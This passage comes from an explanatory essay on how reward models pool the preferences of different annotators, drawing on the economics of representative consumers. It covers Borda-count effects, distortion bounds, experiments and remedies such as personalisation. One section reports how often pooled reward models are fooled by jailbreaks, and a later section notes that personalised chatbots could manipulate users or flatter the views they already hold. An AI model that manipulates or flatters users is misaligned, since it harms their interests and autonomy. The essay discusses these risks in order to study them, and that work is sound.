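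If the first group makes up a share $p$ of annotators, A's average share of wins is $p$ and B's is $1 - p/2$, so A scores higher when $p$ is above two thirds. This threshold rises with the number of versions of C. With $k$ equally bad versions, it is $(k+1)/(k+2)$, which is three quarters for two versions and 90% for eight. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies are especially common here because a language model writes the answers and tends to phrase the same few ideas in many ways.

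Developers can also change the winner by showing C more or less often. The theorem extends to answers drawn with unequal frequencies, and rivals drawn more often count for more in the average. In the example, A wins if C makes up less than a fifth of the answers drawn, and B wins if C makes up more. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions doesn't remove this effect, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

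Halpern and colleagues report that many developers reduce the judgements on each pair to the majority's verdict before they fit the model. The fit then approximates a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. In the example, A beats both B and C, and B beats only C, so the order becomes A, B, C, which is the first group's ranking. Discarding the minority's picks as noise therefore changes how the reward model resolves disagreement.

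### When the scores match average utility

Developers might hope that the fitted scores at least put the answers in order of their average utility to annotators. But very different utilities can lead to the same picks:

| | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First population** | | | |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| **Second population** | | | |
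| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

Suppose that in each of two populations, 60% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Developers see the same comparisons from both, but B has the highest average utility in the first population and A has the highest in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such data, however many comparisons it has. In the second population, the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair, but the fitted scores still put B first.

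Real annotators are less predictable, and how often they change their minds might reveal how strongly they feel. But as the ten-annotator case showed, developers can't use this if the data don't record who made each pick. Shirali and colleagues prove that even when annotators choose with some randomness, the ranking of answers by average utility can't be recovered if there are at least two kinds of annotator and two answers.

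Siththaranjan and colleagues also show when the two orders agree. Each annotator's utility for an answer is the average utility of that answer plus a personal deviation. The fitted scores rank the answers by average utility if these deviations are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer, and if the difference between two deviations is close to zero often enough. The chance that one answer beats another then depends only on the gap between their averages, so the answer with the highest average also wins most often.

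This condition is close to the assumption about random tastes that made the logit model mispredict choices between buses and cars. It is plausible if annotators mostly make careless mistakes, but not if they fall into types with different preferences. In the A, B, C example, anyone who ranks A last must belong to the 40%, so their view of A reveals their views of B and C. The condition also rules out some answers being more divisive than others.

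Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. A minority needs that information to work out how to afford college. Responses that mention the grant have high average utility but lose most comparisons, so training makes the chatbot mention it less.

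The Borda count doesn't capture how strongly annotators prefer an answer, because it replaces each annotator's utility for the answer with its position in their ranking. An annotator who ranks an answer first by a wide margin gives it the same boost as one who barely prefers it to the next. This may sometimes be an advantage, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. As with a representative consumer, choices alone also can't show how much each person's utility should count.

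### Whether pooling can contradict everyone

Kirman and Jerison showed that a representative consumer can prefer a situation that everyone it represents thinks is worse. A pooled reward model can't do this if each answer has its own score, all answers face the same mix of rivals and annotators pick according to their preferences. If every annotator prefers $x$ to $y$, anyone who prefers $y$ to some third answer also prefers $x$ to it, so $x$ wins at least as often as $y$ against every third answer. It also wins every comparison with $y$, so it has a higher Borda count and therefore a higher score. The argument also works for annotators who make random mistakes, as long as each follows their own Bradley-Terry model, because a higher utility gives $x$ a better chance than $y$ against any rival.

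The scores can still contradict a preference that everyone shares if annotators misreport their rankings, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count gives them a reason to misreport. In the example, suppose the 60% pretend to rank the answers A, C, B. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, while C now wins 50% and B only 40%. This puts A first, as the 60% wanted, but the model also scores C above B, although everyone prefers B to C. To do this deliberately, the annotators would have to coordinate and know roughly how the others would vote.

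Reward models also can't give every answer its own score, because they have to score answers that no annotator has seen. One way to build them is to keep a language model's internal description of each answer, a list of numbers called features, and fit a weight for each feature. The score is the weighted sum. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a model with such linear scores can rank two answers in the opposite order from every annotator. Halpern and colleagues' restatement of the theorem covers Bradley-Terry and a wide family of other fitting methods.

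A small example shows how this can happen even when each annotator's own tastes are also linear. Suppose the features are an answer's detail and its humour. 70% of annotators value each unit of detail at 5 and each unit of humour at −1. The other 30% value detail at −2 and humour at 1. They compare all pairs of the following answers equally often and always pick the one they value more:

| Answer | Detail | Humour | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Fitted score |
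|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | −0.04 |
| F | 0 | 20 | −20 | 20 | −0.51 |
| G | 20 | 20 | 80 | −20 | 0.72 |

Everyone prefers E to D, but the fitted model scores E lower. It gives detail a weight of about 0.062 and humour about −0.025, so E's four units of humour lower its score by more than its one unit of detail raises it. The weight on humour comes mostly from F, which loses to D and E in 70% of comparisons. Those comparisons show that most annotators dislike humour, but they don't show that annotators dislike it only a fifth as much as they like detail. If the model gave each answer a separate score, E would score well above D, because E would win two thirds of its comparisons and D only a third.

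The error here is small, since the model predicts that 49% of annotators prefer E when all of them do. Ge and colleagues prove that such errors are possible, but not that they are common. Developers also usually train the features along with the weights, which makes the model more flexible. Halpern and colleagues doubt that unanimity often occurs in practice, and treat respecting it as a minimum standard that every ordinary voting rule meets. They also cite a later result by Hollender and Kraiczy that extends the failure to some richer kinds of model.

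Jerison's large contradictions required Giffen goods, but the annotators in this example have ordinary tastes. The failure here occurs because the model can assign only a limited set of scores.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

Developers who can't identify the answer with the highest average utility can still ask how much worse their choice might be. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility that a training method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method might achieve only half the highest achievable average utility. They assume that every utility is between 0 and 1 and that each annotator follows their own Bradley-Terry model, so an annotator with utility function $u$ picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x) - u(y)))$.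 The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably annotators pick the answer they prefer.

They prove that if each annotator makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

If an annotator comparing the best and worst possible answers picks the worst in 1% of cases, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and this limit is about 2.34.

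The proof uses a population in which 19% of annotators value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.19, and the others average only 0.08. But the minority nearly always picks the special answer, and the majority picks against it about 61% of the time, so every pair of answers splits evenly. This happens because the logistic curve flattens out for large differences in utility. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it changes their picks by only about four times as much. Developers who see only even splits can do no better than guess which answer has the highest average utility.

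A pooled reward model can do worse than this limit. When the penalty for drifting from the starting model is negligible, training moves all the probability to the answer with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is then greater than the limit and at most its square, which is about 5.5 for the same annotators. In the worst case, the model might therefore achieve only 18% of the best possible average utility.

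With the penalty, there is no such ceiling. Suppose nearly all annotators love answer $c$, mildly like $a$ and get no value from $b$, while a tiny minority loves only $b$. If most comparisons involve $c$, both $a$ and $b$ nearly always lose, but $b$ can win slightly more often because of its few supporters. The reward model then scores $b$ above $a$. This does no harm if the trained model can answer $c$, but if the starting model almost never writes $c$ and the penalty stops training from changing that, training chooses $b$ over $a$. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion in cases like this can grow exponentially with $\beta$. If developers don't draw the two answers in a pair independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large.

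Gölz and colleagues designed these examples as worst cases. The exponential one also requires annotators to compare a mix of answers very different from the mix the starting model writes. They leave open how large the distortion can be when the two mixes are the same, as they are when the starting model writes the answers being compared.

The results also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to users' votes between pairs of answers. The top-ranked model is roughly the one with the highest Borda count, which may not be the most useful to the average user. The ranking also depends on which models are compared with each other. Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, which makes the ranking harder to interpret.

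### Experiments with simulated annotators

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) ran the A, B, C example on a language model in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. They asked Google's small Gemma 2 2B model to name its favourite colour. Simulated annotators made 2,048 comparisons between the possible answers. Of the annotators, 60% ranked the colours blue, red, green, and 40% ranked them red, green, blue.

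The model trained with a reward model nearly always answered blue when the only options were blue and red, but nearly always answered red when the researchers added green. The researchers also trained the model with a method that approximates a maximal lottery, a voting rule that picks a mix of answers that no other mix would beat, on average, in majority votes. If one answer beats each of the others, the maximal lottery always picks it. The model trained with this method answered blue whether or not green was available.

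In another test, the preferences of three equal groups formed a cycle, so a majority preferred each colour to one of the others, and all the Borda counts were equal. The model trained with a reward model chose green every time, which the researchers attribute to chance differences in training. The other method chose each colour about a third of the time.

In the experiment, the trained model behaved as the Borda theorem predicts, with only three one-word answers and plenty of data for each pair. But its near-certain answers also depend on a weak penalty. The scores of red and blue differ by only about 0.3, so with a uniform starting model, the penalty weight $\tau$ would have to be about 0.1 or less for the model to answer red 95% of the time.

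In a more realistic test, Shirali and colleagues took a public Anthropic dataset of prompts with pairs of chatbot answers and replaced the human picks with those of three simulated types of user, one wanting long conversations, one medium and one short. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B language model on the pooled picks and measured how often it correctly ranked two test answers by their average value to the three types.

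| Training data | Reward model | Direct preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| One random user's pick for each pair | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| Only picks on which all three types agreed | 93.9% | 71.7% |

The agreed picks are a useful benchmark because, in theory, developers can recover the average from them if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. The comparison suggests that pooling raised the error rate by about four percentage points with either method. Direct preference optimisation made many more mistakes than the reward model even on the agreed picks, so most of its errors had a cause other than pooling. The simulated users cared only about length, which is easy for a model to detect, so the result might be quite different for disagreements about politics or religion.

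Pooling can also favour answers that nobody strongly prefers. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one group strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large group strongly prefers short ones and a third group slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. However, it wins only 50.3% of its comparisons, so its score would be almost level with the others', and it would dominate after training only if the penalty were very weak.

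### Evidence from real people

Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys to find out how often the choice of comparisons matters for real opinions. They sorted respondents by political leaning, estimated how much each group valued each possible reply, and calculated the Borda ranking that a pooled model would learn. Then they varied how often each reply appeared in comparisons.

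The ranking changed for 306 of the questions, or 20%, and the top reply changed for 136, or 9%. Half of the changes required moving less than 23% of the probability from some replies to others. In one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count put the third of the four replies first, while the average of the groups' estimated utilities put the fourth, "not at all likely", first. Moving a fifth of the probability changed the top reply in the Borda ranking.

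For 80% of the questions, no change of this kind affected the ranking, so sensitivity to sampling is common but far from universal. The calculation treats everyone with the same political leaning as identical, which probably hides some disagreement. It also relies on estimated utilities, because the respondents never compared pairs of replies and the researchers didn't train a reward model on their opinions.

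Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on real annotators' choices from the same Anthropic dataset. Annotators judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both halves isn't told which instruction applied to each pair. The researchers tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also measured how often each model agreed with annotators about which answer was more helpful.

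| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness but was fooled nearly seven times as often as the model trained only on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to the Borda count, under which a harmful answer that is very helpful can win enough comparisons to score highly. But almost any way of combining the two sets of judgements would produce a model somewhere between those trained on each set alone, so the experiment doesn't show that the Borda count was responsible. The annotators also followed different instructions, so the experiment is better evidence about mixing two goals than about people with different values.

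In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked directly for disagreement about values by asking 20 Malaysians from different ethnic groups to judge answers to 107 prompts about Malaysian life. Each prompt had three answers from language models, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not and explained why. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. Chua and colleagues conclude that training towards a single winner would discard answers that most people support. They illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

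The 79% is weaker evidence of structured disagreement than it appears. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, about 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The 79% therefore mainly reflects that participants found most answers acceptable. Their written explanations are better evidence that some discarded answers reflect a coherent local point of view.

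Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model. A reward model trained on comparisons scores every answer rather than keeping only the winner. Two answers with similar support get similar scores, so a model trained on those scores will still give both unless the penalty is weak. But an annotator who finds both dates acceptable still has to pick one, and the reward model can't distinguish that pick from one made by someone who thinks the other date is wrong.

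## Which remedies did economists adopt, and do they work for reward models?

Economists who had only national totals also lacked information about how people differed, and they responded in four main ways. Some kept one equation for the whole population but added statistics about how people differ. Others estimated how individuals behave and added up the results. A third group estimated a distribution of tastes instead of a single set, and a fourth replaced the single agent with several and stated how much weight each should get. Macroeconomists also moved to models with many different agents, and Clement notes in *We Beg to Differ* that more powerful computers helped them do so.

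Each remedy has a counterpart for reward models:

| What economists did | Counterpart for reward models | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Added distribution statistics to one equation | A range of scores for each answer | Anonymous comparisons and an assumption about the shape of the range |
| Estimated individuals and added up | A reward model for each person or group | A record of who made each comparison |
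| Estimated a distribution of tastes | A few types of annotator, inferred from their picks | Several linked comparisons from each annotator |
| Used several agents with stated weights | Max-min training, voting rules and ensembles | A decision about whose preferences count for how much |

Blundell and Stoker (2005), in *Heterogeneity and Aggregation*, survey three differences between people that economists have to handle: tastes, risks to income and wealth, and whether people take part in a market. The remedies for reward models deal mainly with tastes.

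### What anonymous comparisons can't reveal

Suppose half of the annotators are certain that answer A is better than answer B, and the other half are certain that B is better. In a second population, everyone is indifferent and picks at random. If each annotator compares A and B once, and developers don't record who made which pick, both populations give A 50% of the picks. Economists call this an identification problem, because two different populations produce the same data and collecting more of it doesn't help.

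A reward model trained on pooled picks can't distinguish an even split from indifference, because both give each answer 50% of the picks. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, writes that such a model can't distinguish full agreement from an even split, but full agreement gives one answer all the picks.

Comparisons with a third answer can sometimes distinguish disagreement from indifference. In the pets example, people picked "cat" over the misspelled "caat" 95% of the time, but picks split evenly between "dog" and each of the other two answers. If people had been indifferent between dogs and cats, they would have picked "dog" over "caat" about 95% of the time, so the even split shows that they disagreed. But the comparisons don't help if half of the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them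 C, B, A. All three pairs then split evenly, just as they would if everyone were indifferent.

Developers can learn more by asking each annotator to judge the same pair twice. Let $p_i$ be the chance that annotator $i$ picks A, and let $m$ be the average of these chances. The share of annotators who make the same pick both times is

$$1 - 2m(1-m) + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i).$$

The first two terms depend only on the pooled share, so any extra agreement measures how much annotators differ. In the earlier case where A got seven picks out of ten, 58% of annotators would repeat their pick if all mildly favoured A, and 100% would if seven firmly preferred A and three firmly preferred B. The method works only if annotators judge the pair afresh the second time, because those who remember their first pick and repeat it will seem more certain than they are.

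Recording who made each pick avoids this problem, because developers can then link a person's judgements of different pairs. If half of the annotators rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, everyone who picks A over B also picks B over C. Indifferent annotators who pick A over B would pick B over C only half the time.

Developers could also ask annotators how strongly they prefer an answer, not just which one they prefer. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a system in which each annotator divides 100% among the answers according to how much they like them. With two answers, an indifferent annotator would report 50% and 50%, and a certain one 100% and 0%. This gives annotators a reason to exaggerate, since someone who mildly prefers A can pull the result further towards A by claiming to be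 certain. The paper therefore proposes charges that make honest reporting each annotator's best choice. The proof assumes that annotators care about how close the final result is to their own opinion and weigh this against the charge. That may be a poor description of people who do the work for pay and never use the model.

### Giving each answer a range of scores

Muellbauer's representative income was a single statistic of the income distribution. The approach of Jorgenson, Lau and Stoker (1982), in *The Transcendental Logarithmic Model of Aggregate Consumer Behavior*, allows total demand to depend on several statistics, including some that describe households' characteristics. For example, suppose the share of income that household $i$ spends on food is $B + C \ln y_i + D z_i$, where $y_i$ is its income and $z_i$ is 1 if it has children and 0 if it doesn't. The group's food share is then

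$$B + C\,\frac{\sum_i y_i \ln y_i}{Y} + D\,\frac{\sum_i y_i z_i}{Y}.$$

The last fraction is the share of total income that goes to households with children. If children raise a household's food share by 8 percentage points, two households with incomes of £100 and £300 have a combined food share 4 points higher when the children live in the richer household than when they live in the poorer one. A model that uses only prices and incomes can't predict this difference.

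To use such an equation, an economist needs surveys that show how income and household characteristics are distributed. *Impacts of Income Distribution on Market Demand* applies a simpler version to meat. It estimates the income distribution, then market demand, and finds that the distribution has a significant effect on demand.

Stoker showed that a survey from a single period can be enough to estimate how total demand responds to average income, as long as the economist knows how the distribution of the population is changing. Suppose households have incomes of either £200 or £600, and spend an average of £80 and £140 on food respectively. If 1% of all households move from the lower group to the higher one and spend like the households already there, average income rises by £4 and average food spending by 60p. If everyone's income rises by 2% instead, the effect depends on how each household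 spends a little extra money, so the same survey gives a different answer.

For reward models, Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a similar remedy, which they call distributional preference learning. Their model gives each answer a range of possible scores, meant to represent how differently people value it. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the predicted chance that an annotator picks $x$ over $y$ is

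$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma(x)^2+\sigma(y)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version divides the probability among a fixed list of scores. Developers can fit both to ordinary anonymous comparisons.

This can fix the pets example. If "cat" has a mean of 0.5 and "caat" a mean of −0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.43, and "dog" has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20, the model predicts that 95% of people pick "cat" over "caat". It also predicts a nearly even split between "dog" and each of the other two.

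But the model draws the two scores in a comparison independently, so it can't represent that a person who likes "dog" also likes "dgo". Suppose everyone prefers correct spellings, half of people prefer either spelling of "dog" to either spelling of "cat", and the other half prefer the reverse. For "dog" always to beat "dgo" and "cat" always to beat "caat", each correct spelling's whole range of scores must be above its misspelling's. Then either "cat" always beats "dgo" or "dog" always beats "caat", though people split evenly on both. Ranges of scores therefore help to detect disagreement, but they don't fully describe it.

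Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the same helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between answers, with the rest coming from the range of scores for each answer. In the version with normal distributions, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined share shows that the model detected the mixture without information on which instruction applied to each pair. In the other version, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the two versions give such different figures for the same data, the measure is better for comparing datasets than for judging the amount of disagreement in one.

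They also tested the models on jailbreaks. To account for disagreement, they scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range instead of its average, so an answer that was helpful but might be harmful got a low score. All the models in the table learned from the combined data.

| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
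| Normal distribution, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

With average scores, both versions were fooled more often than the standard reward model. The improvement came from the cautious scoring rule, which the range of scores made possible. The best version was still fooled more than three times as often as the model trained only on harmlessness.

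### Fitting a model to each person

Economists with household surveys can estimate how individual households behave and then add up their demand. Jorgenson and Slesnick (2008), in *Consumption and labor supply*, did this with American spending surveys and price data. Their equations allow for large differences between households but still add up to an exact formula for total demand and labour supply, and they report that the model explains the patterns in the totals. The British study by Blundell and colleagues used the same kind of evidence.

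The counterpart for reward models is a separate model for each annotator, but one person makes few comparisons. Even a reward model with linear scores needs a weight for every feature, and Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, one of Meta's smaller models. Fifty comparisons from one person are too few to estimate that many weights.

Park and colleagues reduce the problem by assuming that everyone's tastes depend on the same few qualities. Their reward model for person $i$ is

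$$r_i(x,y) = \theta_i \cdot \psi\big(\phi(x,y)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the long list of features, $\psi$ condenses it into a short one, and $\theta_i$ contains the person's own weights. Everyone shares $\psi$, so developers can learn it from all the comparisons together. With 1,000 annotators and a short list of five qualities, they would have 50,000 comparisons to learn $\psi$ and 50 to learn each person's five weights.

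If annotators make too few comparisons even for this, Park and colleagues suggest grouping people with similar tastes and fitting one reward model to each group. Larger groups provide more data but hide more differences among their members. Park and colleagues prove bounds on the errors of both methods, but these bounds depend on whether the short list covers everyone's tastes. Their stronger results also require annotators to be diverse enough to provide information about every quality on the list. For instance, if no annotator cares whether an answer is suitable for a child, the data can't show which answers a parent would prefer.

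Economists can add up household demand without making a value judgement, because a country's bread purchases are the sum of its households' purchases. Rewards have no similar total. Once developers have a model for each person, they can either give each user their own model or decide how to combine the models.

### Sorting annotators into types

The simplest counterpart of a random-coefficients model is a mixture, in which the population contains a few types of annotator and each type has its own scores:

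$$P(x \succ y) = \sum_k \pi_k\,\sigma\big(r_k(x) - r_k(y)\big).$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of annotators of type $k$. A latent-variable model can replace the types with continuous hidden characteristics.

Developers can fit a mixture by starting with a guess at each type's scores and repeating two steps. They first use each annotator's picks to calculate the probability that the annotator belongs to each type. They then refit each type's scores, weighting each annotator's picks by the probability that the annotator belongs to that type. Suppose two types are equally common, and one picks the longer answer 80% of the time while the other picks it 20% of the time. An annotator who picks the longer answer in her only comparison has an 80% chance of belonging to the first type. If she picks it in three comparisons out of three, the chance is over 98%.

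If each person gives only one anonymous pick, the data contain only the pooled share for each pair, so the identification problem returns. Developers could ask each annotator to rank several answers to the same prompt, which would provide several linked comparisons from one person, much as Berry and colleagues used car buyers' second choices.

Developers using a mixture must also choose how many types to allow. If people's tastes vary gradually, the model will still sort them into types, which developers might mistake for real social groups. Gârbacea suggests looking for such types to treat disagreement between annotators as information rather than noise. This is sensible, but there aren't necessarily exactly three kinds of people just because a model predicts held-out picks better with three types than with one.

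### Choosing whose preferences count

Even with several agents in a model, economists still can't rank policies until they decide how to weigh the agents' welfare. Jorgenson (1990) made this a separate step in *Aggregate Consumer Behavior and the Measurement of Social Welfare*. He derived total demand by adding up individual demands, measured each household's welfare, and combined these measures in a social welfare function with explicit ethical assumptions. These included horizontal equity, which treats households in the same position alike, and vertical equity, which favours transfers from better-off to worse-off households. He used the method to study the American standard of living from 1947 to 1985.

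*Social Welfare and Consumption* explains that, to compare households' welfare, Jorgenson also assumed they all have identical, unchanging tastes. Differences in their utility then come entirely from their incomes and characteristics. Developers can't assume this about annotators, since differences in taste are what they are trying to handle.

There are several ways to combine reward models for different people or groups. Park and colleagues study a family of rules that satisfy six conditions from social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences. A common formula for such rules is

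$$W_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln \sum_i w_i\, e^{\alpha u_i},$$

where $u_i$ is an answer's value to group $i$, $w_i$ is the group's share of the population, and $\alpha$ sets how much extra attention goes to the worst-off. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the formula gives the average. As it becomes very negative, it gives the lowest value that any group gets. Max-min training uses this extreme, training the language model to improve the result for whichever group is currently worst off. According to Park and colleagues, Chakraborty and colleagues developed an approach based on this egalitarian principle in 2024.

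The choice of rule can change which answer wins. Suppose answer A is worth 0.9 to 95% of people and 0.2 to the other 5%, while answer B is worth 0.5 to everyone. The average favours A by 0.865 to 0.5, but max-min favours B. The formula also favours B once $\alpha$ falls below about −10. Max-min lets the worst-off group decide the outcome, even if that group is one person.

Max-min also requires information that comparisons can't provide. Return to the college chatbot that can either mention or omit the Pell Grant, and suppose the two answers have the following values:

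| | Well-off students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the grant | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Omit it | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Max-min chooses to mention the grant, since the lowest value is then 0.4 instead of 0.1. But adding 0.6 to both of the low-income students' values would raise them to 1.5 and 0.7 without changing any of the students' choices. Max-min would then omit the grant, since the lowest value would be 0.5 instead of 0.4. Developers can't tell from the data which set of values is right, even if they know who made every comparison. The cautious rule that reduced jailbreaks has the same weakness when the range of scores represents different people.

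Adding a constant to a group's values doesn't change which option has the higher average, but rescaling them can. Dividing the low-income students' original values by three would make omitting the grant the better choice on average. If annotators choose with some randomness, a fitted score measures the strength of a preference relative to the annotator's inconsistency, so a careful person with mild preferences can look the same as a careless person with strong ones.

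Voting rules such as the maximal lottery avoid this problem because they use only the share of people who prefer each answer, so anonymous comparisons are enough. But a majority of students would vote to omit the grant, and no rule based only on majority votes can account for how much the others need it. Developers must therefore either ignore the strength of preferences or make assumptions about it, and they can at least state which they have done.

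### Replacing one model with a weighted ensemble

*Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025), an AI project that directly cites the economic literature on representative agents, tries to reproduce a population's survey answers. It contrasts using one language model as a representative agent with using a weighted group of simulated people. The method tests whether several agents can represent a population whose individual members the researchers never observe, but it doesn't train a reward model.

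The researchers first generated up to 300 short profiles of imaginary people, based on attributes such as political ideology and attitude to risk. A language model answered the survey questions as each of these people would. The system favoured kinds of profile that produced varied answers, and wrote new profiles for questions on which the simulated people agreed too much. The researchers then used a regression to weight the simulated people so that their combined answers matched the real survey's published percentages. The regression also kept the group small, retaining 58 of the 300 simulated people in one run.

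They tested this on 14 waves of the American Trends Panel, a Pew Research Center survey, holding back 15% of the questions in each wave. The average squared error on these questions was 0.014, which corresponds to an error of about 12 percentage points in the share of people who gave each answer. Two other ways of generating the simulated people, one of which used profiles derived from census data, had squared errors of 0.025 and 0.029, or about 16 and 17 points. Each survey cost about $0.80 to simulate.

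The weights were essential. On a survey about trust in science, giving every simulated person equal weight raised the squared error from 0.0087 to 0.0332, roughly doubling the typical error from 9 to 18 points. But both alternatives in the main comparison were also weighted ensembles, so it shows that varied profiles work better but not how much an ensemble improves on a single well-chosen model. The held-back questions came from the same surveys as the questions used to set the weights, so the results don't show that the ensemble can predict opinions on a new subject.

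In an appendix, Wang and colleagues prove when a single agent can represent a population. Every possible mix of agents has a representative agent if and only if averaging any patterns of answers that single agents could give always produces a pattern that a single agent could also give. If each person always gives the same answer, "yes" or "no", no individual can match a population that splits evenly. A language model that answers at random could, so the researchers think the condition is more likely to hold for language models than for people. The Bradley-Terry model fails the condition because the pooled choices of people who each follow it can break its rule that odds multiply, as in the example of the dog lovers and cat lovers.

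They also prove that more than one ensemble can match the same population. Half the simulated people answering "yes" and half answering "no" gives the same percentages as everyone answering at random, so the identification problem applies to ensembles too. The weights may predict the totals well, but nobody should interpret them as the sizes of real groups. For example, in an experiment with the World Values Survey, simulated Americans reweighted to match answers from Hong Kong had a lower average error for Hong Kong than simulated Hong Kong residents did, although the Hong Kong group was often more accurate on the questions where the two populations differed most.

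### Separate models for separate users

If developers can fit a model to each person, they could also give each user a chatbot that follows their own preferences, as Gârbacea advocates, so nobody would have to accept an average. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats, a pooled model will favour directness, even though a chatbot could easily serve both groups. She describes personalisation as a Pareto improvement, meaning that some users gain and nobody loses. As evidence, she cites gains of 15 to 30% over models without personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model can adapt its output to a particular user. These results support the claim that models can learn individual habits from a few examples, but they don't measure whether people are better off over months of use.

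Personalisation costs more to run, but probably less than a separate model for every user. Developers can store each person's preferences as a small set of extra parameters for a shared model, and Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of these sets on a single graphics processor. Memory speed still limits such systems, and they have no information about new users. Getting enough data is harder. Gârbacea notes that even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of preference judgements. Spread over a million users, 300,000 judgements would be less than one each, so most of the information would have to come from users' own conversations.

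A model that learns someone's preferences may also infer their politics, health or finances, and this information could help it manipulate them. It could also keep giving people opinions they already hold, or satisfy their current tastes so well that they have less reason to reconsider them. Gârbacea acknowledges these risks but argues that pooled training has the opposite fault of making everyone's views more alike. She cites a study in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. Pooling annotators' preferences is only one possible cause of that effect.

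She proposes limiting what developers personalise. Style, tone, length and technical level can vary freely. Sensitive subjects and questions of value need safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has learned about them. Factual accuracy, safety information and rules about content that could harm other people should be the same for everyone.

These limits also weaken the claim that nobody loses. Personalisation can satisfy everyone if the answers one user gets don't affect anybody else, as with a preference for short replies. But people also disagree about which requests are too dangerous to answer, and a user who gets their preferred rule can put others at risk. Developers need a single rule for such requests, so they still have to combine conflicting preferences. Gârbacea suggests doing this through open deliberation and procedures that let people challenge the result,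 much as legal systems make rules for citizens with different values.

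## Where do consumers and annotators differ?

Gorman, Eisenberg and Jerison studied people who spend their own money on their own goods. Annotators spend nothing, and they all judge the same answers. Some of the economic results therefore have no counterpart in reward models, and others apply in a different form.

| | Consumers | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| What each person evaluates | Her own basket | The same answers as everyone else |
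| What limits her choice | Her income and the prices | The answers that developers show her |
| What gives her more influence | More income | More comparisons |
| What changes people's influence | Taxes, benefits and wages | Recruiting or rejecting annotators |
| What the fitted agent is for | Mostly predicting the effects of modest changes | Finding the answers with the highest scores |

The pairing of income with comparisons is an analogy, not an established result.

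### Straight lines and curves

Gorman's condition is about how people divide an extra pound among goods, and annotators aren't dividing money. The inconsistency in Emma and Fred's average purchases came from income effects, so it can't arise with annotators. But Gorman's reason for needing straight Engel curves carries over. When Engel curves are straight and parallel, total demand depends only on total income. Similarly, if the chance of a pick rose in a straight line with the score gap, the pooled share of picks would depend only on the annotators' average gap. In the Bradley-Terry model the chance follows a curve, so the average gap doesn't determine the pooled share.

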